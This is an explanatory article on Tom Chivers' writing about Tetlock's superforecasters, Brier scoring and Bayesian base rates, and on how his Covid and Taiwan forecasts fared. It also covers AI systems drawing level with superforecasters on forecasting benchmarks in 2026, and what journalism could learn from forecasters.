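# Tom Chivers on forecasting, superforecasters and prediction markets

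## What is superforecasting, and how does Tom Chivers explain it?

Superforecasting is making unusually accurate predictions about world events, stated as probabilities and scored against what happens. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock coined "superforecaster" for roughly the top 2% of performers in his forecasting tournaments. Tom Chivers, a British science journalist, has been explaining Tetlock's work to general readers since at least 2018, at UnHerd and elsewhere. His first book, *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), is about the rationalists, an online community that tries to reason in explicit probabilities. *How to Read Numbers* (2021) and *Everything Is Predictable* (2024) followed. He also presents a podcast with the psychologist Stuart Ritchie, first called The Studies Show and now Science Fictions.

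### Tetlock's experts

Chivers likes to begin with the cold war. In a piece for UnHerd (2018), he describes how, in 1984, Tetlock joined a National Academy of Sciences committee on preventing nuclear war. Its conservatives wanted a tough line against the Soviet Union, and its liberals thought that line was strengthening the hardliners in the Kremlin. A few months later Mikhail Gorbachev took office and began to open the country up. Both camps took this as proof that they had been right. The conservatives credited the tough line, while the liberals thought reform would have come without it, and faster.

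Tetlock responded by having experts make predictions that could be proved wrong. Nearly 300 experts each made about 100 predictions on questions with set dates, such as whether the yen would be higher against the deutschmark in a month's time, and put a percentage on every answer. The study ran from 1987 to 2003, and Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The average expert did about as well as "a dart-throwing chimpanzee", a phrase of Tetlock's that Chivers often repeats. Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that simple extrapolations of past trends beat all the humans.

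Some experts did clearly better than others, though, and the difference was explained by their style of thinking rather than their politics or, for the most part, their knowledge of the field. Tetlock called the weak forecasters hedgehogs, people who apply one big idea to everything and feel sure of themselves. He called the better ones foxes, people who combine many small ideas and doubt their own ability to predict. Chivers reports the finding without the animal names. He says that people who expected to be wrong sometimes, and learned from it, did well, while those who thought the world was simple did badly.

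### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecast of 60% is not wrong just because the event doesn't happen. Judging it requires many forecasts from the same person. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches the results. When a calibrated forecaster calls things 60% likely, about 60% of them happen.

A weather forecaster can be well calibrated just by giving the yearly average chance of rain every morning, but those forecasts are no use to anyone. Tetlock therefore also measured discrimination, which is how far a forecaster gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Chivers explains this without using the term in his April 2020 column for UnHerd, saying that forecasters earn bonus marks for being confident and right, and lose extra marks for being confident and wrong.

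The Brier score rolls both qualities into one number. For a single yes-or-no forecast it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. Take a forecast of 65%, the confidence Chivers gave to each of the three Covid predictions at the end of that column. If the event happens, the score is (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225. If it doesn't, the score is (0.65 − 0)² = 0.4225. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time.

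If a forecaster's 65% predictions come true 65% of the time, their average score is 0.2275. That is barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, so a handful of such forecasts isn't enough to distinguish skill from luck. If the same person exaggerates and says 90% about the same events, the average worsens to 0.29, because the occasional large penalty (0.81) outweighs the many small gains. Tetlock's version of the score adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2 and every score here doubles.

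### The Good Judgment Project

In his second body of work, Tetlock asked whether anyone could do better, and whether people could learn to. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five university-based teams competed to forecast hundreds of geopolitical events, most of them between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers picked questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of online volunteers. The volunteers were mostly American men, with an average age of forty, and most had postgraduate training.

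Each year the project put its top 2% of forecasters into teams together. About 70% of these superforecasters kept their rank the following year. This is the best evidence that the skill is real, since nearly all of them would have dropped out of the top group if they had only been lucky. The project's margins, which Kokotajlo collected from Tetlock's book, are below. He reads each percentage as the reduction in the Brier score.

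| Comparison | Margin |
|---|---|
| Project against the control group's combined forecast, year 1 | 60% |
| The same, year 2 | 78% |
| Project against rival university teams | 30% to 70% |
| Ordinary teams against the average of the crowd | about 10% |
| Prediction markets against ordinary teams | about 20% |
| Superforecaster teams against prediction markets | 15% to 30% |

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays £1 trades at 30p, the traders as a group treat the event as about 30% likely. Metaculus, a forecasting website that appears often in Chivers' later writing, pools and scores its users' probabilities without betting.

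The project's most famous result is weaker than Chivers reported. He wrote in 2018 that superforecaster teams beat the best of the rest, including CIA analysts, "by a huge margin". Tetlock had put their lead over a market of professional analysts with access to classified information at 25% to 30%. The Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) traces the claim to an unpublished study that compared the two groups unfairly. The study weighted the amateurs' forecasts by each person's past accuracy and the analysts' by how confident each felt at the time, and the first method is known to give better results. A fair comparison left the amateurs 10% ahead, a gap too small to be statistically significant. It is still remarkable that amateurs with a search engine roughly matched analysts with classified information.

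Forecasting skill also turned out to be partly teachable. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that the project gave some volunteers less than an hour of training on probability, base rates and common biases, which cut their Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Chivers tried a version of the training in November 2018, at a Good Judgment workshop with people from banks and intergovernmental bodies. One technique was to break a question into parts. Chivers suggests that someone asked for the chance of a Labour-led government before the following June might say 60% on instinct. But that would require an election (50% at best) and then a Labour win (not much better than 50%). Multiplying the two gives about 25%.

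The group also put 60% on the European Parliament consenting to a Brexit withdrawal agreement by 1 April 2019. Chivers heard that the superforecasters' figure was similar. Parliament did not consent until January 2020, so the group's forecast scored 0.36. One miss proves very little, and Chivers was already calling the 60% "deeply optimistic" when he published, a little over a week after the workshop.

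### The wedding, and Bayes

The technique Chivers explains best is the outside view, which he illustrates with the same example in 2018 and in an article on Taiwan, Chivers (2021). You are at a wedding and someone asks how likely the marriage is to last for life. The couple seem very happy, so you say 90%. That is the inside view, which starts from the details of the case. The outside view starts from the base rate, which is how often such events happen in general. About 40% of British marriages end in divorce, so you start at 60%, then adjust for what you know about the couple.

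*Everything Is Predictable*, his book on Bayes' theorem, describes this as Bayesian updating. The base rate is the prior, the probability one holds before looking at the case, and each detail of the case is evidence that moves it. How far it moves depends on how much more common the evidence is when the answer is yes than when it is no. Suppose a long courtship is twice as common among couples who stay together as among couples who divorce. The prior odds of 60 to 40 double to 120 to 40, which is 75%. Looking happy at the altar is much weaker evidence, because couples who later divorce looked happy too. If it is only 1.1 times as common among couples who stay together, the estimate rises from 60% to 62%. The guest who jumped to 90% was in effect treating a happy face as six times as common among couples who stay together.

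Tetlock, whom Kokotajlo quotes, says only that superforecasters are "closer to Bayesians" than other people. There is also some direct evidence for the outside view, which means comparing a question with similar past cases. When the project asked trained forecasters which of its principles they had used, this was the only one associated with significantly better forecasts. Kokotajlo sensibly cautions that questions with an obvious set of past cases may simply be easier.

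### What goes with accuracy

The Studies Show returned to the subject in March 2025, when Chivers and Ritchie discussed the research on superforecasters in *Episode 66*. The episode's reading list goes beyond Tetlock's popular book and includes a paper that challenges his work.

Tetlock calls predictions too loosely worded to be proved wrong "vague verbiage", and the list includes research on how people interpret "likely" and "a serious possibility". The CIA analyst Sherman Kent used "a serious possibility" in 1951 to describe the chance of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia, and had odds of about 65 to 35 in mind. His colleagues had agreed on the wording, but the odds they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

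The main source on who forecasts well is *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), which analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events. The best forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge, in a group already above average on both. They were also more open-minded, spent longer on each question and revised their forecasts more often. Another paper on the podcast's list finds that people who update often, in small steps, are more accurate, which is roughly what a Bayesian would expect when news arrives a little at a time. Tetlock goes further in *Superforecasting*, his 2015 book with Dan Gardner, and rates commitment to updating and self-improvement as about three times as powerful a predictor as intelligence. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind that figure and did not find any.

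In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues credited teamwork and training with part of the project's success. The podcast's list includes research arguing that teaming up does not make superforecasters better. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, in the journal *Psychological Science*, challenges the original analysis of both teamwork and training, arguing that it did not control for differences in method. Chivers' 2018 article had presented group discussion and re-averaging as giving a "real, measurable improvement", which now looks like the least settled advice in the article. The case for the individual superforecasters, who repeated their results year after year, does not depend on whether teamwork helps.

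### Can every future have a probability?

Chivers wants probabilities because people need them to make decisions. Expected value is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. In the April 2020 column, he writes that a 10% chance of ten deaths is as worrying as one certain death. Nobody sensible plays Russian roulette, even though the chance of surviving is 83%.

All of this assumes that there is a probability to multiply. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, and the economist John Kay deny that there always is. Probability theory suits some uncertainties, such as roulette or life insurance. Under what King and Kay call radical uncertainty, people understand the causes of events too poorly to know the probabilities. They argue that we knew pandemics were likely, but didn't know enough to put a number on a virus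 emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. In their view, inventing a number gives spurious precision, and it is better to ask "what is going on here?" and be willing to answer "I don't know".

Chivers (2020) replies with near disbelief in *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty*. He agrees that people mistake models for reality. Goldman Sachs's finance chief claimed to have seen 25-standard-deviation events several days in a row, which Chivers takes to mean that the model was wrong. He recommends using wider error bars and leaving some probability for the unforeseen. Good Judgment's forecast for the 2020 Bolivian election, for instance, gave 3% to "someone else or another outcome". He considers saying "likely" instead of 60% a return to vague verbiage.

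He then works through two of the book's examples. King and Kay think "I don't know" is the sensible answer to whether there will be another global financial crisis within ten years. Chivers counts perhaps two in the past century, so he starts from 20% and adjusts. The second example is whether Osama bin Laden was in the house at Abbottabad. Barack Obama's advisers put the probability at anything from about 30% to 95%. Chivers starts from Pakistan's 32 million households, which gives any one of them a one in 32 million chance.

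Neither example works as well as he thinks. To get from one in 32 million to even odds, the intelligence has to be about 32 million times as probable if bin Laden is in the house as if he isn't. Nearly all the difficulty is in judging that ratio, which is what the advisers disagreed about, and the base rate doesn't help with it. For financial crises, two in ten decades is too little data to estimate the rate precisely. If decades are independent, the record is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

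Chivers also claims the methods are "agnostic to the size of the question". Tetlock's research supports a narrower claim. The accuracy of the experts he studied fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead, and he sees no evidence that anyone can forecast geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the very obvious. The tournament also used only well-defined questions with deadlines.

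But Chivers's argument doesn't depend on forecasters showing skill at ten years. A base rate with honest error bars is still more useful to a pension fund or a ministry than "I don't know", and people can check it later. On shorter-term questions, there is evidence against the charge of spurious precision. When researchers rounded the superforecasters' numbers to coarser steps, accuracy dropped, so the fine distinctions carried information. The Wuhan example is also weak, because governments needed the chance of a pandemic in a given year, which Chivers puts at about 1%, rather than the probability of that exact event.

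King and Kay are more convincing when they ask "what is going on here?" The superforecaster Michael Story, one of Chivers' sources on Covid, has made a similar point, which the Institute for Progress quotes. Dominic Cummings, then a senior adviser in Downing Street, found that some of the most useful material he received in the pandemic was qualitative explanation of how things worked, rather than forecasts. A minister can't learn how a virus spreads from a percentage. That is a reason to want explanations as well as numbers, but Chivers reads King and Kay's book as a case for doing without the numbers.

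### AI forecasters in 2026

In the last year, AI systems have more or less caught up with the superforecasters Chivers wrote about. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that scores AI systems and humans on their forecasts of future events. Early in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* still had the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points. By July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems as statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models, most of which would be familiar to anyone who attended Chivers' workshop.

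Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as of October, on an index where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all happened, which is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest, but its main objection is sound. The human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, and the AI systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems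 copy market prices, which ForecastBench shows them for some questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked this in August and found that no entrant, including the superforecasters, clearly beat the price it was given. This is in tension with the original tournament, where the superforecasters beat markets by 15% to 30%.

Metaculus avoids stale scores by giving its professional forecasters and the AI systems the same live questions. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points a question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap was 0.26 points by summer 2026, far too small to tell from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but it is fair to describe the two groups as equal on ordinary questions.

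It may not extend to conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on these about a year earlier, and that researchers at the institute still rate them below top superforecasters. Chivers' Taiwan forecasters had to answer several conditional questions, including whether the United States would defend the island if China attacked.

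## How did the forecasts he published on Covid and Taiwan turn out?

Chivers has published some forecasts of his own, mostly about Covid, and has reported other people's. The three he made in April 2020 did badly, though three are far too few to judge anyone by. The Taiwan forecast he reported in July 2021 gave a 14% chance of a serious conflict. There was no conflict, but that is very weak evidence about whether 14% was right.

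### What could anyone have predicted?

Chivers (2020) made his three forecasts at the end of "Did anyone predict coronavirus?", his UnHerd column of 22 April 2020. The Sunday Times had just accused the British government of missing the warnings in January, and the government had published a long rebuttal. Chivers thought nobody could have known in January or February how bad the outbreak would be, and that it seemed obvious only in hindsight.

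His main evidence is a University of Massachusetts survey of 18 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts. On 16 and 17 March, the researchers asked them how many confirmed cases the United States would have by 29 March. The average guess was 20,000, and the actual count was 122,653. Only three had allowed for a number that high even in their worst case. Over 12 days, cases grow sixteenfold if they double every three days but only fourfold if they double every six, so small errors about growth quickly become large errors about totals. The count also depended on how fast the country expanded testing, which virologists had no special ability to foresee.

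Chivers then cites a forecast by Tom Liptay, a highly rated superforecaster. On 25 March, when the US announced its 1,000th Covid death, Liptay gave an 80% chance that the total on 13 April would be between 3,000 and 50,000, with a best estimate of 12,000. The actual total was 22,108. His range ran from about a quarter of his best estimate to about four times it, which is a sensible way to express doubt about a growth rate. Chivers thinks superforecasters were doing better than the experts largely because they admitted how little they knew. But it's easy to be right with a range that wide, and this was one forecast. Liptay and his colleague Michael Story had answered only three questions in the Massachusetts project, and Liptay told Chivers that the results were "mainly statistical noise".

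Chivers left out a much worse forecast. On 20 February, a group of Tetlock's superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the World Health Organization (WHO) would report more than 200,000 Covid cases a month later. The Winton Centre's *New blog*, from a Cambridge University group that studies how to communicate risk, adds that the superforecasters saw no reason to change this two weeks later. Good Judgment's public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open, had asked about the same total since late January, when the WHO had reported 2,798 cases. Its question, *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), closed on 19 March with the answer "More than 200,000". The superforecasters' 3% therefore gets a Brier score of 0.94, where 1 is the worst possible.

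Chivers must have seen the figure, because his column discusses at length the blog post that contains it, Scott Alexander's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Slate Star Codex, 2020). Alexander counts the figure and the stock market's record high on 12 February as evidence that prediction was hard. Chivers makes the same argument but omits the figure, and tells readers that superforecasters have "done better" than the experts.

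A single miss doesn't prove much about the superforecasters, and it would be a stretch to conclude from it that superforecasting doesn't work. The Winton Centre criticises them for overconfidence, calling 3% "about as low as you'd go without claiming certainty". That counts against Chivers' explanation of their success, since in February they were not admitting how little they knew. They also left their forecast unchanged for two weeks, which is odd for people who usually do well by updating often.

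Their vaccine forecasts followed a similar course but ended better. UnHerd (2020) reports that in May 2020 superforecasters gave a 5% chance to large-scale distribution of an approved vaccine by April 2021. By September they had raised it to 70%. The vaccine was distributed in time, so the May forecast scores 0.90 and the September one 0.09, where lower is better. Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID-19* quotes Tetlock, who thought the experts had been very good at warning of the basic danger but might be less nimble once the crisis was under way. That seems fair, though a minister deciding in February whether to buy masks needed the early warning more than the later updates.

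### Preparing for a disaster nobody can predict

Chivers argues that in January the government should have said with confidence that a disaster might be coming, even though it could not have said with confidence that one would. His conclusion doesn't depend on anyone having forecast the pandemic well. Someone who is 90% sure there will be no pandemic thinks there is a 10% chance of one, and a 10% chance of something terrible is worth spending money on. Liptay advised preparing for the 95% outcome, one worse than nearly all the others you can imagine, rather than the 50% outcome.

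This is right, but how much preparation it justifies depends on the probability. By 1 April 2021 the official UK death toll was about 127,000. A 10% chance of that many deaths means about 12,700 expected deaths, and a 3% chance means about 3,800. Either would justify stockpiling protective equipment. Closing schools and businesses in February is harder to justify at 3%, because the harm is certain and enormous. (The superforecasters' 3% was for a global case count within a month, so they may well have thought a serious pandemic at some point was more likely than that.) By July 2021 Chivers was claiming that "quite drastic early steps" would have been justified. That claim needs either a probability well above 3% or an estimate of the steps' harms and benefits, and he gives neither.

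Anyone who follows his advice will also raise many false alarms. Alexander's example is the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who warned about Covid early. She had also warned about Ebola in 2014, quoting an official projection of a million cases, but there were about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this as a failure, because Tufekci's point was that Ebola might become a catastrophe, and warnings like hers may have helped to contain it. That is a reasonable defence of one warning, but it makes the policy hard to check, because when a disaster doesn't happen, the preparations may have worked or may have been unnecessary.

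### Three forecasts at 65%

At the end of the column Chivers resolved to do better and to keep score. He made three predictions, with 65% confidence in each.

| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50,000 confirmed UK Covid deaths by 1 April 2021 | About 127,000 | 0.4225 |
| UK schools reopen to children of non-key workers before the May half term | No in 2020, yes by 2021 | 0.4225 or 0.1225 |
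| The WHO's best estimate of the infection fatality rate is 0.1% to 0.5% by 1 April 2023 | No single WHO estimate | 0.4225 or 0.1225 |

The deaths forecast was clearly wrong. LBC's *Further 52 deaths within 28 days of testing positive for Covid-19 recorded* (2021) gives a total of 126,816 for 2 April, so the total for 1 April was 126,764. The count based on death certificates that mention Covid is about 150,000. The official toll had passed 50,000 in November 2020, when BBC News' *Covid* put it at 50,365.

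Many experts were also too optimistic that month. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. The experts' median forecast for UK deaths by the end of the year was 30,000 and the public's was 25,000, according to CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's*. The official figure was 75,346. Chivers had at least given a 35% chance of more than 50,000 deaths, though his forecast allowed three more months for them to occur.

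The schools forecast contains a mistake. Chivers gives the start of half term as "Monday 31 May", but in 2020 that was a Sunday, and half term in most of England began on 25 May. The date fits 2021. The mistake was already in the column when UnHerd first posted it, so it didn't come from the later reprint. If he meant 2020, he was wrong, though not by much in England, where primary schools took back three year groups on 1 June. Schools in Wales reopened at the end of June and those in Scotland in August. If he meant 2021, he was right, because schools had reopened to everyone by the autumn of 2020. 2020 is the far more natural reading, because in April of that year people wanted to know whether schools would open in the next few weeks. On 19 May, as UnHerd's *Tom Chivers* page records, he published an article headlined "Is it safe to reopen schools?"

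The infection fatality rate is the share of all infected people, tested or not, who die. Chivers made his forecast depend on the WHO's best estimate of this rate, but there may never have been one. Health Policy Watch's *Less than 1% Of All Infected Individuals May Die From COVID-19* reported the WHO's first public figure, in 2020, which was only "less than 1%". According to Ramos (2022), in *No, WHO has not said COVID-19 no worse than the flu*, the WHO told PolitiFact in January 2022 that it had no single global estimate but that earlier studies had put the rate at around 0.6%, which is just outside Chivers' range.

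*Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data* (Ioannidis, 2020) found rates much lower than the early estimates, and could be used to support scoring the forecast as correct. The WHO's own journal published the paper, but that doesn't make its result the WHO's estimate. The 2023 deadline is also a problem. Vaccination and earlier infections made the virus less deadly to the average person who caught it, and Chivers didn't say whether he meant the rate in an unprotected population or the rate at the time. There was no vaccine in April 2020, so the distinction was easy to miss.

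Chivers's average Brier score is 0.42 if all three forecasts are counted as wrong, and 0.22 if the ones on schools and the fatality rate are counted as right. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so whether he beat a coin toss depends only on how the wording of those two forecasts is read. It seems fairer to count the schools forecast as wrong, and it is probably best to leave the fatality forecast unscored.

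Even the strict reading proves little. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes three independent predictions at 65% will get two or more of them wrong about 28% of the time:

3 × 0.35² × 0.65 + 0.35³ ≈ 0.28

A forecaster whose 65% predictions come true only half the time will miss at least two out of three 50% of the time, which is less than twice as often as a well-calibrated forecaster would. Telling the two apart reliably would take about 85 forecasts. Chivers' three forecasts also weren't independent. A longer and deadlier epidemic would have raised the death toll and kept schools shut, so a single misjudgement about the virus could have made him wrong about both deaths and schools.

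### Did he keep score?

UnHerd reprinted the column on 28 December 2020 with the three forecasts unscored, although the one about deaths had proved wrong the month before. In January 2022 Chivers (2022) admitted that "an embarrassing number" of his pandemic forecasts had been wrong, without going through them. He then made 11 new ones for the year and promised to review them all at the end of it, but he doesn't seem to have published that review. Vox's journalists did publish a review of theirs, *22 predictions we made in 2022, and the 6 we got wrong* (Walsh, 2022).

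Three of the new forecasts were about the virus itself. Chivers gave a 75% chance to more than 20,000 UK deaths within 28 days of a positive test, which happened (0.06). He gave 90% to the WHO naming another "variant of concern", but it named none (0.81). He gave 30% to Omicron still being the dominant strain at the end of the year, but it was (0.49). Their average score is 0.45, a little worse than the strict score for 2020.

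Chivers's 90% forecast of a new variant of concern is an instructive mistake because he reached it by the method he recommends. The WHO had named five such variants in about two years, or 2.5 a year. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 92%. But five events in two years is a short record. The virus kept changing, much as Chivers expected, but the WHO treated Omicron's many descendants as forms of Omicron and did not name a new variant of concern. His forecast about Omicron's dominance failed for the same reason, so the two misses are closer to one mistake than to two separate ones.

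He also predicted that between 30% and 60% of people in low-income countries would have had a vaccine dose by 2023. He didn't say how confident he was, so that forecast can't be given a Brier score.

### The Taiwan panel

The Taiwan forecasts in Chivers' July 2021 article came from six anonymous superforecasters, who had previously worked on Covid variants and shared their estimates with him. Their main question was how likely China and Taiwan were to have a conflict that killed at least 100 people before 2026.

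They started with the base rate. China had not invaded Taiwan since the nationalist government fled there in 1949. If the chance of an invasion were 50% in every five-year period, the chance of getting through 14 periods, or 70 years, without one would be

0.5¹⁴ = 1/16,384

or about one in 16,000. So one of the forecasters concluded that the probability for the next five years had to be below 50%.

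This is correct, but it rules out very little. If the chance were 14% per period, 14 quiet periods in a row would still happen about 12% of the time. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Here that gives 1/16, or about 6%, which is a more useful starting point than "below 50%".

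The calculation also counts the wrong thing, because the panel's question was about a conflict with at least 100 deaths, which need not be an invasion of the main island. Chinese and Taiwanese forces fought over smaller islands in 1955 and 1958, with hundreds of deaths each time. Depending on where the five-year periods begin, one or two of the 14 include such a conflict, which gives a base rate of 7% or 14%. Nothing comparable has happened since, so a forecaster would have to decide how much weight to give the 1950s.

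The forecasters then considered the details of the case, several of which raised their estimates. China was catching up with the US militarily and sounding more aggressive, while Taiwan had spent its money on things like fighter jets, which one forecaster expected Chinese missiles to destroy on the ground. American forces had spent years on the war on terror, and American voters might not want to fight for Taiwan. Other details lowered the estimates. A failed invasion would be a disaster for any Chinese leader, and each had a reason to leave the risk to a successor. The balance of power still favoured the US in the short term, and China could afford to wait. The six forecasters' final estimates ranged from 8% to 23%, with a median of 14%.

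They also made conditional forecasts. If China invaded, the median estimate was an 83% chance that the US would come to Taiwan's aid. Multiplying the two medians gives the chance of a clash between the US and China:

0.14 × 0.83 ≈ 0.12

That is roughly one in nine. It is probably a little high, because the 83% applies to an invasion, while the 14% also covers smaller fights that the US might have stayed out of.

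The panel gave China a 57% chance of winning a war that began before 2026, and 66% for one that began between 2031 and 2035. One forecaster explained that China wouldn't start a hopeless war, so if it did start one, its chances had to be above 50%. The 57% therefore applies to a war that China chose to start, presumably at a good moment, rather than one that broke out by accident in 2021.

As with Covid, Chivers concludes that a 14% chance of something this bad deserves serious preparation. The panel estimated that American imports from China, worth about $470 billion a year, would fall by 20%. He also asked the forecasters about escalation to full-scale or nuclear war, but they hadn't discussed it. Even at a low probability, nuclear war would outweigh everything else in an expected-value calculation, so the forecast lacks its most important estimate.

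Chivers describes the period both as "before 2026" and as "the next five years", which would run to July 2026. Both dates have passed without such a conflict. China kept up the pressure, including with drills around the island that it called "punishment" for a Taiwanese president's inauguration speech, according to the background to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island*. The conditional forecasts can't be scored because the condition was never met.

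The 14% forecast scores 0.02, much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, while a forecast of 1% would have scored 0.0001. The result does little to show whether 14% or 1% was the better forecast, because peace was likely under both, at 86% and 99%. Peace therefore favours the 1% by a ratio of only 1.15, so a reader who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible should now lean towards 1% by about 54 to 46. At that rate, it would take 22 peaceful five-year periods, more than a century, to favour 1% by 20 to one. Scoring the same six people on many other questions would be much quicker, but they are anonymous, so Chivers' readers can't look up their records.

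## What does he want journalism to learn from forecasters, rationalists and prediction markets?

Chivers wants journalists to state how likely things are, and to warn readers about disasters that probably won't happen. He reached this view by criticising his own early coverage of Covid. After trying forecasting himself, he became less hopeful that other journalists would join in.

### A headline that could hardly be wrong

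In his April 2020 column for UnHerd, Chivers used his own January article, headlined "China's coronavirus will not be the next Black Death", as an example of what was wrong with the press. By his reckoning, the headline would have been wrong only if Covid had killed about 30% of the world's population. He groups this vague headline with "be alert, not afraid", which no outcome could contradict. He asks why he hadn't also told people to stock up on protective equipment if he thought there was a real chance of disaster.

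He blames incentives more than ignorance. Journalists and officials have bosses to please and reputations to protect, so it is safer for them to write what everyone else is writing. If they warn of 10% risks and have the odds right, nothing happens nine times out of ten, and they look like the boy who cried wolf. Even after ten such separate warnings, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none has come true.

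Keeping score, the remedy he took from the superforecasters, helps less with this than one might expect. A writer who gives 10% to things that happen 10% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. A colleague who dismisses them all with 0% scores 0.10, almost as good. The Brier score doesn't account for how much harm each event would do, so it barely rewards a writer whose readers were ready for a pandemic. An editor who wanted to reward warnings would have to consider how much harm ignoring them would have done, as in the expected-value argument.

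### Deadlines and readers

In March 2021 Chivers took questions on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Someone asked why more journalists don't make forecasts and check them. Chivers replied that his own "absolutely stink", and that forecasting isn't his main job. Good forecasts take time, he said, and a writer who has spent the day interviewing scientists for a 5pm deadline has none left. He also found it artificial to add a forecast to the end of an article on vaccine manufacturing. The exercise was still useful because it made him decide what he meant by "likely", but he valued it less than he had before trying it, and doubted it would ever be standard in opinion pieces.

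Peter Wildeford, another forum user, jokingly turned this into a proper forecast. He asked whether Chivers meant a 95% chance that, within five years, three leading American publications would not be putting a testable forecast in a fifth of their articles. The five years ended in March 2026, and it seems safe to score the forecast as correct.

Chivers also defended journalism. A daily paper goes from nothing at 11am to a full edition by 9pm, so there is no time for a full fact-check. It also has to sell, so it can't, to use his example, lead every day with the news that a thousand people died of malaria. If one paper prints only what matters, Chivers says, a rival can print celebrity gossip and put it out of business.

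This is a fair excuse for news reporters, but a weaker one for columnists, and Chivers describes himself as mainly an opinion writer. In the same session Haydn Belfield pointed out that two New Statesman journalists, Stephen Bush and Jeremy Cliffe, made predictions and reviewed them at the end of each year. Journalists can write an annual list when they aren't facing a 5pm deadline. Forecasting sites can help too. Metaculus' *Sigal Samuel* collects the public predictions of a Vox reporter and shows the site's community forecasts next to them. Metaculus also has a page of 11 questions under Chivers' name.

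Rob Bensinger, a rationalist who took part in the session, thought Chivers was setting too high a standard. He argued that most people can become well calibrated with an hour or two of practice, even if they know little about the subject. A forecast of 55% at the end of a confident article is useful because it shows readers how unsure the writer is. Bensinger also warned that writers want their articles to flow and can mistake the smooth version for what they believe.

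Chivers said he would take this into account. He added that he had done a calibration exercise with the Good Judgment Project and was, to his surprise, "quite good and underconfident". An underconfident forecaster's 70% predictions come true more than 70% of the time. He gave no scores, so it's hard to say how much the result means, but the result doesn't conflict with his handful of poor Covid forecasts.

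In an interview with the newsletter Anti-Apocalyptus, Chivers describes his method as setting one line of evidence against another. Someone once told him that he never seems to reach a conclusion, and he was flattered. That is in some tension with his complaint about noncommittal headlines. Ending with a probability would let him reach a conclusion without pretending to be certain.

### The bloggers who warned early

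Chivers thinks some people wrote about Covid in the right way, many of them rationalists. The blogs Slate Star Codex and Put A Num On It told readers "weeks before the rest of us" that stockpiling was fine and masks might help. In early February, the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan was criticising the media for playing the virus down. Chivers quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who regretted trusting the US Centers for Disease Control over "contrarian rationalist nerds and tech tycoons on Twitter".

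Chivers spent time with the rationalist community for *The AI Does Not Hate You*, which he calls a portrait of "truth-seekers and weirdos", and he told the EA Forum that he loved the community without quite belonging to it. He concedes that his favourable view may partly be survivorship bias, because he may be picking out the people who turned out to be right and forgetting the rest. But he doesn't think the bias fully explains his view, because he was following the arguments as they happened.

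Chivers thinks rationalists warned early about the pandemic partly because they are comfortable with probabilities, so they could prepare for one they thought unlikely. But he gives more weight to incentives, since a blogger has no editor to embarrass and less to lose from a false alarm. He also told Anti-Apocalyptus that many rationalists lack a social filter and say what seems true to them even when it gets them into trouble. Such people would warn early whether or not they were good at probability.

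There are good reasons to doubt how much credit the bloggers deserve. Chivers followed their arguments live, but that doesn't remove survivorship bias, because he had already chosen whom to follow. A fair test would list every alarm the same writers had raised over several years and count the false ones, but he doesn't provide such a list. Following their advice also carried little risk, since a household that buys extra food in February loses very little if the virus fades away.

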